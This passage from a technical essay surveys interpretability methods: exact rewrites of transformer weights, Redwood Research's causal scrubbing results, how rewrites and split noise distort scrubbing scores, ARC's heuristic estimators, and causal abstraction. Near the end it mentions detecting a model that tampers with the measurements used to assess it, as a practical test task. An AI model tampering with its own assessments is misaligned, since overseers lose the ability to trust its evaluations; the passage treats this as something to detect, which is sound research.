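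Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, ranked the heads of trained models by gradient before and after rescaling them in ways that left the models' outputs unchanged. In 66 tests on text classifiers, the two top-three lists shared a median of one head. Kim also removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from a sentiment classifier, once using the ranking from the original weights and once using the ranking from the rescaled weights. The two selections differed in only four heads, but one pruned model was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%, close to chance. This was the largest gap in 14 such tests. Kim proves that suitable rescalings can produce any ranking, provided that none of the relevant gradients is zero.

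Model compression methods sometimes do such rescaling in practice, shifting scale from one matrix to another before pruning. Kim found that balancing the paired matrices before measuring, or scoring each head by the effect of deleting it, gave the same decisions for both versions of a model.

One objection to treating all these versions as equivalent is that training produces one particular W_Q and W_K, so the lengths of the keys are facts about the network a researcher has. Yao and colleagues accept this, but answer that such facts belong to the weights and the training process rather than to the function, and that anyone who wants to generalise from them should show that they recur across training runs. That seems right, and it leaves room for studying the weights themselves, since someone interested in how training allocates scale between queries and keys has a good reason to look at quantities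 that the substitution rule treats as arbitrary.

### Folding in normalisation and rotating the residual stream

Elhage and colleagues leave out normalisation in most of their equations, but real transformers usually normalise the residual stream before each layer uses it. The standard method, layer normalisation, has four steps:

1. Subtract the average of the vector's coordinates from each coordinate.
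2. Divide by the standard deviation of the coordinates.
3. Multiply each coordinate by a learned weight.
4. Add a learned bias to each coordinate.

The next layer then usually multiplies the result by a matrix W and adds a bias B. *Further comments*, a set of notes for the interpretability software TransformerLens, explains how to absorb the last two steps into that layer. Write z for the vector after step 2, as a row, W_ln for the diagonal matrix of learned weights, and b for the learned bias. Then

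(zW_ln + b)W + B = z(W_lnW) + (bW + B).

With single numbers, if normalisation computes 3z + 1 and the layer multiplies that by 2 and adds 5, the combined result is 6z + 7. Someone who looked only at the layer's weight would see a 2, although the network never uses it without the 3. TransformerLens combines the weights this way by default when it loads a model, and *Further comments* argues that it never makes sense to treat the two sets of weights separately.

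Step 1 is also linear, so it can move into the matrices that add to the residual stream. A head's value bias can move into the constant that the whole layer adds. Attention weights sum to one, so the weighted average of the values includes the same bias whichever tokens the head attends to.

Step 2 can't be folded in because it isn't linear. Doubling the vector doesn't change the normalised result, and no matrix multiplication can reproduce that. *Further comments* says that treating the divisor as a constant is good enough for most questions, but this is an approximation and needs its own justification. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* describes removing the division from a small language model through further training. This changes the model's weights and can change its outputs, so it isn't an exact rewrite either.

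Once normalisation is reduced to the division, the residual stream can be rotated. Choose a rotation matrix R, multiply every matrix that adds to the stream by R, and multiply every matrix that takes input from it by Rᵀ on the other side. A vector x becomes Rx, and a layer that used to compute Wx now computes

(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx.

For example, rotating (3, 4) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3). A layer that took the first coordinate now takes the second and still gets 3. Both vectors have length 5, so normalisation divides them by the same number. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* confirms that rotating the stream rotates every normalised input by the same amount. The learned weights in step 3 have to be folded in before the rotation because they treat each coordinate differently, so rotating first could change the model's output.

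Elhage and colleagues conclude that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture gives no special role to its individual coordinates. The claim "coordinate 17 of the residual stream encodes the past tense" can be true of a network and false of its rotated copy, whereas "the past tense is encoded along direction v" stays true if v is rotated too. Rotation also preserves lengths and angles in the residual stream, while exact rewrites of the queries and keys can change theirs.

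A transformer's MLP layers apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons before that step would generally change the result, but reordering them would not. The objection to interpreting coordinate 17 of the residual stream therefore doesn't apply to interpreting neuron 17 of an MLP layer, except that the neuron's number is arbitrary.

### Results from the parenthesis checker and the induction heads

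Redwood Research used such a rewrite in its experiments on the parenthesis checker. Under the hypothesis being tested, two of the three important heads rely on head 0.0, the first head in the first layer, which computes the proportion p of parentheses that are open and encodes it along one direction of the residual stream. The researchers wrote this head's output as φ(p) plus a residual. They swapped φ(p) only between strings that gave the same result on the test of whether a string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of open and closed ones. The residual could come from any string.

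This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. An otherwise identical hypothesis that used the head's full output instead of φ(p) also recovered 88%, which suggests that the residual carries little that the later heads use. But the test wasn't very sensitive. When the researchers replaced head 0.0's entire output along these paths with its output on a random string, they still recovered 84%, so a completely wrong φ might have lowered the recovered loss by only about four percentage points.

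When the researchers added their account of the third important head, which describes the head's input separately at each position in the string, the score fell to 72%, corresponding to a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a classifier that always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have had a loss of only 0.57. A score of 72% therefore doesn't mean that the scrubbed model still worked well.

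The induction study used a language model with two attention layers, with eight heads each, and no other layers. Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", so the next token should be "ley". In the standard account of induction, a previous-token head in the first layer has already marked the earlier "ley" as coming after "urs". The query from the second "urs" matches that mark, so the induction head attends to "ley" and copies it.

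To test this, the researchers had to give an induction head's queries, keys and values different inputs. They made a separate copy of the first layer's output for each, and split the previous-token head's output into the part from the previous token and the part from everywhere else. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports the scores on a different scale from the parenthesis checker's. The intact model had a loss of 0.160, which rose to 0.213 when the researchers took the induction heads' outputs from another text. The scores are percentages of this 0.053 difference.

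| Hypothesis | Queries alone | Keys alone | Values alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, with attention weights from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three heads rewritten as identity attention plus a residual | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

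The last row depends on the fact that heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 often attend to earlier copies of the current token. If "Democratic" occurs three times, such a head might give the copies weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. All three copies have the same value v, because in this model a first-layer head's values contain no information about position. The head's result is therefore 0.5v + 0.3v + 0.2v = v, the same as if it attended only to the current token. Attention weights taken from another text would fall on unrelated words, which explains why the earlier hypotheses did badly on queries.

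The researchers rewrote each of these heads using a = b + (a − b), where a is the head's actual output and b is its output if it attends only to the current token. They called this restricted attention "identity attention" because its attention matrix is the identity matrix. They kept b from the real text and took the residual a − b from a different text. This raised the score for queries from 87% to 97% and the overall score from 76% to 86%. Adding a rule for cases where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after quotation marks, raised the overall score to 89%. Leaving the heads intact had given 91%, but that hypothesis doesn't specify what the heads do.

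These results are good evidence that the standard account leaves out a lot, at least for this small model. The evidence for the final version is weaker, because the researchers used the scores to decide what to change, so its high score is partly a product of the search. Their interpretation also mostly specifies which paths carry important information, without translating the activations into features a person would recognise.

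### A neuron that carries two features

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Such neurons are hard to interpret because no single description fits them. Redwood Research shows how a rewrite can help, using a toy model with one neuron and two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂. The neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs:

(c·x₁ + d·x₂)² = c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cd·x₁x₂.

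Training sets the weights c and d. If the two inputs are about equally important and usually zero, making both weights non-zero can be best, so that one neuron represents both features. The right-hand side of the equation has one term for each feature and a third for the interference between them. The hypothesis is that the first two terms explain the model's performance and the third is noise with no further explanation. To test this, the researchers replace the interference term with its value on another, randomly chosen input.

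Suppose c and d are both 1, the correct answer is x₁² + x₂², and the dataset contains only the inputs (2, 1) and (1, −1). The correct answers are 5 and 2. The neuron outputs 9 and 0, so the interference terms are 4 and −2. Exchanging them changes the outputs to 3 and 6 and the errors to −2 and 4, but the average squared error is still 10. The hypothesis passes because it correctly predicts the average squared error caused by interference, even though it doesn't predict the error on each input.

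The paper addresses the objection that this rewrite is vacuous because it treats each part of the model as if it carried one feature and puts everything that doesn't fit into an error term. It responds that this is intended, because the model represents both features and tolerates random interference. A successful test gives some assurance that the model isn't doing anything more complicated.

This is a good answer because the test could have failed. Suppose a second neuron computed −2x₁x₂ and cancelled the interference, so that the intact model made no errors. After the exchange, the interference would no longer match the correction, the outputs would be −1 and 8, and the average squared error would rise from 0 to 36. The test can therefore detect some structure in the error term, although splitting the term into parts and resampling them separately would bias the test.

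The rewrite helps less with finding the features. In the toy model, the researchers already knew that x₁ and x₂ were the right ones. For a real network, someone would have to propose a list of features before the test, and Redwood Research says this method doesn't provide one. The explanation would also have to be as large as a version of the model in which every feature had its own components. The researchers find it hard to see how they could have avoided this.

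## Why a test's verdict depends on the rewrite

Rewriting a network's computational graph without changing its outputs never changes its average loss, but it can change the average loss after causal scrubbing. A true hypothesis can therefore pass under one rewrite and fail under another, and a rewrite can also improve a false hypothesis's result.

### Identical and separate copies of the input

Once a researcher has unfolded the graph G into a tree with a copy of the input for each path, the tree computes a function F of n inputs, where n is the number of paths. In an ordinary run all the copies are the same, so

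F(x, x, …, x) = f(x).

Any graph that is extensionally equal to G must give f(x) when every copy of its input is x. When the copies differ, it can give something else. For example, x and x + x − x are the same function, but the first unfolds into F(a) = a and the second into F′(a, b, c) = a + b − c. With 3 in every place, both give 3. With 3, 5 and 1, the second gives 7, which isn't the function's value at any of those inputs.

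Causal scrubbing works by making the copies differ, so E_scrubbed depends on F and not just on f. The argument for the substitution rule covers only quantities determined by the outputs, such as the average loss E[f(x)]. A researcher may explain f′ in place of f, but can't assume that f′ would get the same score.

Redwood Research proves that the test's mixed inputs give each node of the interpretation values with the same joint distribution as in the real data. It also proves that, among all the ways of filling the n copies that have this property, causal scrubbing uses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one. If the set of possible inputs is finite, only one distribution has the highest entropy. But n is the number of copies in a particular graph, so the theorem determines how to mix the inputs only after someone has chosen the graph. It therefore doesn't single out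 one correct test for each claim about a network.

### Adding and subtracting an irrelevant input

Suppose each input is a pair (x₁, x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The model returns x₁, which is also the correct label, so its squared error is always 0. The hypothesis is that x₂ doesn't matter, which is true.

Now rewrite the output as (x₁ + x₂) − x₂. This is extensionally equal to x₁, but the graph has two copies of x₂, and the hypothesis allows a researcher to replace both. If both copies take the value r from the same random item, the output is x₁ + r − r = x₁ and the error is still 0. If they take values r and s from two different items, the output is x₁ + r − s:

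| r | s | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | x₁ | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | x₁ + 2 | 4 |
| −1 | +1 | x₁ − 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | x₁ | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely, so the mean squared error is 2. Shuffling the labels gives the same error, since two unrelated values of ±1 differ by 2 half the time. So the true hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss if the copies of x₂ come from the same item and 0% if they come from different ones. Writing the output as (x₁ + 10x₂) − 10x₂ and resampling the copies separately raises the error to 200 and lowers the loss recovered to −9,900%.

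Redwood Research faced a general version of this choice. Suppose a hypothesis treats four activations as unimportant. R and S feed one important node, and X and Y feed another. A researcher could take all four from one random item, take R and S from one item and X and Y from another, or take each from a different item. Redwood Research considers all three reasonable experiments that correspond to subtly different hypotheses. It uses the second by default.

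It gives two reasons for not sampling every unimportant node separately. First, doing so "is not well-defined", because an equivalent model with different nodes would be sampled completely differently. Second, the mixed inputs should keep some of the correlations found in real data, though the researchers weren't sure which ones matter.

The default has the same weakness as sampling every node separately, although it arises less often. The result can depend on how the expression is grouped into nodes. In (x₁ + x₂) − x₂, one copy of x₂ feeds the node that computes x₁ + x₂ and the other feeds the final subtraction. Both nodes are important because they carry x₁, so the default samples the copies separately and the error is 2. If a single node computes x₁ + x₂ − x₂ from three inputs, both copies feed that node, so the default samples them together and the error is 0.

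One defense of this dependence is that the graph G is part of a hypothesis in causal scrubbing, so two rewrites are two hypotheses and can get different scores. Redwood Research points out that independent sampling allows more swaps and so makes a hypothesis more specific. It also uses the dependence on purpose. It describes rewriting as extremely expressive, and found that with some care it could use rewrites to set up the experiments it intended.

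This defence works well if the nodes in G are parts of the network. If one component computes x₁ + x₂ and another subtracts x₂, an error of 2 shows that both need the same value of x₂. But if the network just returns x₁, the same error comes from the researcher's algebra. E_scrubbed is the same in both cases because it depends only on G and the chosen swaps, so the researcher can't tell from the score which case applies.

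### Noise that shrinks when it is split

A rewrite can also make a hypothesis look better than it should. Suppose a model's output is the correct answer plus noise ε, with mean 0 and variance 1, so its mean squared error is 1. The hypothesis leaves the noise unexplained, so the test resamples it. Resampling ε as a single term leaves the error at 1. But ε can be rewritten as ε/2 + ε/2. Each half has variance 1/4, and the variances of independent terms add, so resampling the halves separately gives an error of only 1/2.

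The same calculation covers the earlier example. A noise term with variance 1 can be written as a sum of copies of itself with coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on. In the intact model the copies vary together, so the variance of their sum is (a₁ + a₂ + …)². When a researcher resamples the copies separately, the variance is a₁² + a₂² + ….

| Rewrite | Variance in the intact model | Variance after separate resampling |
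|---|---|---|
| ε − ε | 0 | 2 |
| ε/2 + ε/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ten copies of ε/10 | 1 | 1/10 |
| 2ε − ε | 1 | 5 |

With enough equal pieces, the noise almost disappears from the scrubbed model. Redwood Research warns that this bias lets a hypothesis ignore something that helps the real model. If the split lowers the error by 1/2, the hypothesis can omit a feature that also lowers it by 1/2 and still match the original loss, so a score of 100% could come from two mistakes that cancel out.

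### A false hypothesis about a guessing game

Splitting noise is a fairly mild form of cheating, since the hypothesis might be right. Redwood Research also built a case where a plainly false hypothesis makes the model look much better than it is. The input is a number and a mode, which is EASY half the time and HARD the other half. The task is to give the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that is hard to predict without computing it. The model can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know".

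| Mode | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The model can't compute hashes. Its best strategy is to guess in EASY mode, for an average of 0.5, and to answer "I don't know" in HARD mode, since guessing there would average −5. Its overall average is 0.25.

The false hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode. The graph has only an input node and an output node, so causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one for which the hypothesis gives the same output. Suppose that correct answers and guesses are each 0 or 1 equally often. For a HARD input whose correct answer is 1, half the replacements are other HARD inputs with the answer 1, and the model still outputs "I don't know" on these, which scores 0. The other half are EASY inputs on which the model guesses 1. That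 output is correct for the original HARD input, so it scores 10. The average score in HARD mode therefore rises from 0 to 5.

In EASY mode, half the guesses turn into "I don't know", which lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.25. The overall average is (5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625, more than ten times the true figure. The model has learned nothing about hashes. The hypothesis contains the correct answers, and the researcher used them to choose the replacements.

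Requiring the scrubbed score to be close to the original would expose the gap between 2.625 and 0.25. But in a larger model, as with the noise, the surplus could offset the effect of something the hypothesis omits elsewhere, and the total score might look right.

### Three sines that equal one

In the comments on Redwood Research's appendix, a reader suggested comparing the scrubbed model's outputs with the original model's outputs instead of comparing their average losses. The reader gave the example of a network that has learned sin(x) but is tested on data where every label is 0. A scrubbed model that outputs cos(x) has the same mean squared error, so comparing losses gives the hypothesis a perfect score even though the scrubbed model computes a quite different function.

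The reply was that the researcher chose the wrong quantity to explain, and that someone who wants to know why the network computes sin(x) should measure its distance from sin(x). The reader answered that with a complicated network, nobody knows in advance which function to compare it with, whereas the original outputs are always available.

The reply to that was a network with three components:

f(x) = sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x).

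Suppose two components produce a behaviour and a third suppresses it, so that their outputs sum to sin(x). An explanation that mentions only one sin(x) matches every output exactly but leaves out most of the network. Requiring outputs to be close reduces the number of false explanations that pass, but it doesn't solve the problem of parts that cancel. Requiring every output to match would also mean that explanations again have to account for noise.

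The scrubbed score again depends on the grouping. Suppose the hypothesis is that only the first component matters. If a researcher takes the other two from the same random item, they cancel and the output doesn't change. If they come from different items, and x is spread evenly over a full cycle, the mean squared change in the output is 1.

Separate sampling is more useful here, because the two cancelling parts exist in the network and are missing from the hypothesis. In the example with x₁ and x₂, it penalised a true claim because of terms that were in the rewritten formula but not in the network. So no fixed rule about what to sample together suits both cases. The researcher needs some other reason to think the graph's nodes correspond to parts of the network.

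### An adversary who adds detail

Redwood Research proposed a fix in which a second person tries to undermine each hypothesis by adding claims about structure that the hypothesis ignored. The researcher then runs the test again. If the estimate changes a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important.

This requires a way to combine two hypotheses, which Redwood Research calls "join". Under one definition, join(h₁, h₂) permits a swap only if h₁ and h₂ both permit it. In an equivalent definition based on graphs, the researcher adds nodes that do nothing to both hypotheses until their graphs have the same shape, then gives each node of the joined interpretation a pair of values, one from each hypothesis.

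In the hash game, the adversary can add the claim that the output depends on the mode. The combined hypothesis no longer allows swaps between EASY and HARD inputs. The average score returns to 0 on HARD inputs and 0.5 on EASY inputs, and the overall score falls from 2.625 to the true 0.25. For the split noise, the adversary can claim that each half carries the exact value of ε. The two halves must then match, and the variance returns to 1.

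A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* suggests that a researcher could look for the set of allowed swaps that makes a hypothesis look worst, instead of making every swap it allows. The commenter thought this was equivalent to joining the hypothesis with an adversary's. A reply pointed out an even harsher test that no join can produce, in which the researcher replaces every value in a supposedly interchangeable group with the worst one.

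The scheme fails when the adversary uses a different rewrite. Suppose the first researcher writes x₁ as (x₁ + x₂) − x₂ and the adversary writes it as (x₁ × x₂) × x₂, which equals x₁ because x₂² = 1. The first graph has a node for the sum x₁ + x₂, and the second has a node for the product x₁ × x₂. A claim about which sums are interchangeable doesn't determine which products can be swapped, so the definition of join can't be applied.

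Combining the two graphs doesn't help much. The average of the two expressions also equals x₁, and its graph contains both nodes. But any other weighted average equals x₁ too, and nothing in the network determines the weights, which affect the error. If the researcher resamples each copy of x₂ separately, the error is 2 when all the weight is on either expression and 1 when the weights are equal.

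Redwood Research calls this "a pretty bad problem" because it considers the substitution rule very important in practice. Without join, neither side can hold the other to its claims, and each has only a score for its own graph. According to the appendix, the problem is unsolved, and the Alignment Research Center had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without success.

### Heuristic arguments

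The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to align AI systems, supplied most of the ideas behind the adversarial scheme. ARC's own version of the problem is more general. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the expression's value. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a complete proof, a heuristic estimator always gives an answer and revises it when someone supplies another argument.

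A heuristic estimate can treat two quantities as independent by default, until an argument connects them. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the default estimate of the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is 1/(ln N)². The estimate for x and x + 1 is the same until someone points out that one of them must be even. Causal scrubbing also treats activations as unrelated unless a hypothesis connects them, so its results can likewise be corrected when someone points out a missed connection.

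Two properties that Christiano and colleagues want from an estimator would together remove the dependence on rewrites. The first, which they call respect for proofs, is that the estimate of X must not be negative if the estimator is given a proof that X ≥ 0. The second is linearity, which means that the estimate of X − Y is the estimate of X minus the estimate of Y. If someone proves that X = Y, then X − Y ≥ 0 and Y − X ≥ 0, so neither estimate can be below the other, and X and Y get the same estimate. Given a one-line proof that (x₁ + x₂) − x₂ = x₁, such an estimator would have to assign both versions of the model an error of 0.

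The paper's own candidate lacks this property. Cumulant propagation moves through a circuit node by node and tracks means, covariances and cumulants, which extend the idea of covariance to three or more quantities. Any cumulant it doesn't track counts as zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of X with Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y with Z. If nobody has computed the covariance of X with Z, the method takes it to be 0 and estimates

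E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2.

A square can't have a negative average. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which brings the estimate to 0.42. Christiano and colleagues could make this correction for covariances, but they didn't know how to do it for higher cumulants without making the running time grow exponentially. Replacing every negative estimate with 0 would discard information and could break linearity. They knew of no estimator with all the properties they wanted.

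In a restricted version of the method, arguments are easy to combine. Each argument is a list of pairs of nodes whose covariances should be considered, so two people can combine their arguments into one longer list. This is roughly how join combines swaps, and it has the same limit, because both lists must refer to nodes of the same circuit.

Later results suggest that the difficulty is partly computational. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), no fast estimator can be linear, respect proofs and always give probability estimates between 0 and 1, assuming that the complexity classes P and PP are different, as computer scientists generally believe. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues add the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Resampling split noise separately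 violates the spirit of this principle, because anyone who knows about the split can predict that the estimate will be too low. Christiano and colleagues tried to make the principle testable by requiring errors to average out over many problems. They found that even for products of normally distributed variables, computing an accurate estimator of a simple linear form is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula.

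### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* describes. The goal is an algorithm that uses an explanation of a network's structure to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The explanation can be as long as the network and as hard for a person to read, because it is meant for the algorithm to use.

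The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but it roughly means that the algorithm must not rely on unseen inputs resembling the ones it has checked. Suppose a rough calculation predicts an average output of 0, and the algorithm then checks 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs and gets 1 on each. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic one would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, unless the explanation included a reason for the other inputs to behave the same way.

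The first version of this goal had a loophole much like the lookup table and the constant zero function. The explanation could state the average output, and the algorithm could repeat it. ARC fixes this by adding a second input c, the context, and requiring good estimates of the average output for randomly chosen values of c. An explanation has limited length, so it can't list an answer for every context if there are enough of them. Causal scrubbing has no comparable requirement, since it tests a hypothesis against a single average.

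*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) makes progress on networks without learned structure, using fully connected layers with random weights. Its method, a refined form of cumulant propagation, never runs an input through the network. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was more accurate than sampling for computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of over 100. Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of fixed depth and a small enough required error, the method's running time is lower than that of sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, although the experiments mostly used ReLU. The saving comes from storing the cumulants in a factorised form that leaves the final estimate unchanged, so this factorisation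 is itself an extensionally equal rewrite.

ARC has also estimated the accuracy of the small transformers from Gross and colleagues' work on compact proofs. By approximating the error terms, it got figures much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds. Unlike those bounds, the estimates can be too high.

None of this shows how to combine two people's accounts of a trained network when they have drawn different graphs. A random network has no learned structure for them to disagree about. In a 2026 overview of ARC's research, one of its members writes that ARC doesn't fully understand how to encode structure or what to do once someone points it out, and that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this kind.

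The overview also describes an extreme rewrite called obfuscation, which keeps a program's outputs the same but prevents any efficient observer from learning anything else from the code. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be obfuscated. If someone did this to a network's weights, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC plans to avoid the problem by recording structure as training adds it to the weights, but there is no worked example yet. Such a record would give researchers a reason to prefer some descriptions of a network over others with the same outputs, which the outputs alone can't provide.

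### What the scores meant to Redwood Research

Redwood Research stopped working on these problems before solving them. The researcher who regretted being so sure what the scores meant wrote that a result of about 95% would have made it tempting to call an explanation basically correct. The actual results suggested that the explanations were "partially correct", and it was unclear whether they were good enough to use in aligning AI systems or so incomplete that they were nearly useless.

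The researcher proposed using the scrubbed loss only as a target in the search for explanations, and judging the explanations by whether they help with another task. For example, a good explanation might help someone construct inputs that fool the model, or tell apart cases in which the model uses different mechanisms. Language model developers already do something similar when they train models to predict text but judge them largely by what they can do. This would also offer some protection against rewrites that make a hypothesis look better than it is, because a hypothesis that scores well only through split noise is unlikely to help anyone predict when the model will fail.

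In a later review, Shlegeris considers the negative results, such as the one on induction heads, the main contribution of the work. They led Redwood Research to abandon interpretability within a few months. He is glad of that, and wishes the team had never tried to produce faithful explanations. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of anything larger than a toy model, and he doesn't expect anyone to, so measuring faithfulness no longer seems very important to him.

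He thinks explanations score badly because they are unimpressive, not because of the method, and that a single score for a whole explanation requires something as elaborate as making every swap at once. The dependence on rewrites complicates this a little, since separating nodes that belong together can also produce a low score. But Redwood Research's main experiments used graphs built largely from the network's own attention heads, where a low score usually does reveal something the explanation left out. A reply to the review also points to successes on very small models, including an account of how a network does modular arithmetic, which held up well under a version of the test.

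Shlegeris recommends that people who work with model internals test their techniques on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to assess it. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his interpretability team made a similar move, giving up ambitious reverse-engineering for work it can test on proxy tasks. ARC is still pursuing the harder aim. In *Returning to ARC*, its new executive director calls the search for mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet" and plans to spend the next six months mainly on it.

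## Which inputs the equality covers

Whether two functions agree on every input depends on which inputs count. In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. A simpler rule counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The two rules agree on every year from 1901 to 2099, because the only century year in that range is 2000, which is a leap year under both. They give different answers for 1900 and 2100.

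Suppose a network classifies years as leap or ordinary, and a researcher has tested it only on the years from 1901 to 2099. If it gets all of them right, its answers match both the full Gregorian rule and the simpler rule that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. The researcher can use either rule to explain the network's average loss on those years. But the two rules give different answers for 2100, and the 199 test results provide no evidence about which answer the network would give.

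### All inputs, a dataset or a single prompt

The average loss depends only on the items in the dataset D, so explaining it requires equality only on those items. But Chan and colleagues require their graph G to match f on the whole domain X, which contains every possible input to f, including items that aren't in D.

The stronger requirement excludes rewrites that rely on peculiarities of the dataset. For example, if a network's loss is zero on all of D but not on all of X, the constant zero function isn't a permissible substitute.

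This also affects causal scrubbing, which combines activations from different inputs. Suppose a network computes ReLU(a + b), and the dataset contains only the pairs (3, −1) and (0, 2). Both pairs add to 2, so a researcher who required equality only on the dataset could drop the ReLU and write a + b. If the test combines the 0 from the second pair with the −1 from the first, the original graph gives 0 and the rewritten one gives −1. Requiring equality on all pairs of numbers would have ruled out this rewrite.

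What counts as "every input" still depends on the choice of X. For a language model, X could contain every token sequence the model accepts, or only the kind of prompt used to study induction. If the researcher sets X equal to D, the two requirements are the same. X can even be a single prompt, as with replacement models that contain corrections to make them exact on that prompt.

### Interchange interventions

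Causal abstraction also compares a network with a simpler model, and the domain matters there too. In Geiger and colleagues' version of the theory, a causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the other variables. An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value by replacing its mechanism with a constant. Roughly, the simpler model is an abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two have matching results.

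In an interchange intervention, the chosen value is the one that the variable takes on some other input. An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that correctly adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum S, which it stores in a hidden state L, and then adds the third number. The test has three steps:

1. Run the simple model on (1, 3, 5), where S is 4 and the output is 9, and on (4, 5, 6), where S is 9 and the output is 15.
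2. Run it on (1, 3, 5) again, but with S set to 9. The output is now 9 + 5 = 14.
3. Run the network on (1, 3, 5) with L set to its activation on (4, 5, 6), and check whether the output is 14.

An output of 14 is evidence that L stores the sum of the first two numbers. If the network and the simple model agree in this way on all inputs, L plays the same causal role in the network that S plays in the simple model. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which they agree, and it can be below 100% even if the network answers every ordinary question correctly.

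Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. Here the hypothesis also has to predict how the output changes, which makes the test harder to pass by accident. But the swapped values still come from inputs in the domain. If the first two numbers were equal in every input, L could store twice the first number instead of the sum of the two, and the test wouldn't detect the difference. Moving L's value from the run on (4, 4, 6) into the run on (1, 1, 5) would give 8 + 5 = 13 under either hypothesis.

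### A model that gives credit to the wrong input

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* uses this problem to argue against causal abstraction. Its example is a model M with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each of which is 0 or 1. X₃ copies X₁, and the output X₅ copies X₃. Another variable, X₄, does not affect the output. So X₁ causes the output and X₂ is irrelevant. The only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

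The proposed explanation, M*, is a chain in which Y₂ copies Y₁ and Y₃ copies Y₂. It would describe M accurately if Y₁ stood for X₁, Y₂ for X₃ and Y₃ for X₅. But suppose Y₁ stands for X₂ instead. This mismatched translation from M to M* is

τ(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅) = (x₂, x₃, x₅).

M* counts as an abstraction of M only if translating the values in M gives the values in M*, both in ordinary runs and when X₃ and Y₂ are set to the same number.

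| Input (X₁, X₂) | X₃ and Y₂ | M, translated: (X₂, X₃, X₅) | M*: (Y₁, Y₂, Y₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | left alone | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | left alone | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0, 0) | set to 1 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | set to 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0), not in the domain | left alone | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The first four rows match. The only other interventions set the middle variable to the value it already has, so M* passes as a valid abstraction of M, even though it attributes the output to X₂. The mistake shows up only in the last row.

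M* agrees with M on every input under consideration, so one could object that it should count as valid. The post replies that mechanistic interpretability aims to understand a network's intensional properties, meaning how it computes its outputs, and to use that understanding to predict outputs on new inputs. Someone who finds that a network adds its two inputs can predict its answer for any new pair, but relying on M* would give the wrong answer for (1, 0).

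One commenter wanted to keep explanations that hold only on a narrow set of inputs. Models sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they normally receive but fail on inputs constructed to fool them, and it is still useful to explain the normal cases. The commenter suggested attaching a condition to such explanations, here x₁ = x₂. The author replied that M* would make correct predictions under this condition but still wouldn't be a good mechanistic explanation of M on those inputs.

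This seems right. "X₂ causes the output" is false of M even at (1, 1), because changing only X₂ to 0 would leave the output at 1. The condition x₁ = x₂ is still worth stating because it specifies where the predictions of M* hold, which is all some readers need to know.

The causal model already contains the information that the abstraction test misses. According to Geiger and colleagues, one variable depends directly on another if changing the second changes the first under at least one setting of the remaining variables. This definition covers every combination of values, including (1, 0), so X₃ depends on X₁ and not on X₂. The test misses this distinction because it runs M on only two inputs. Checking which variables depend on which would solve the puzzle, but it would help less with a real network, where most activations depend at least slightly on most of the input.

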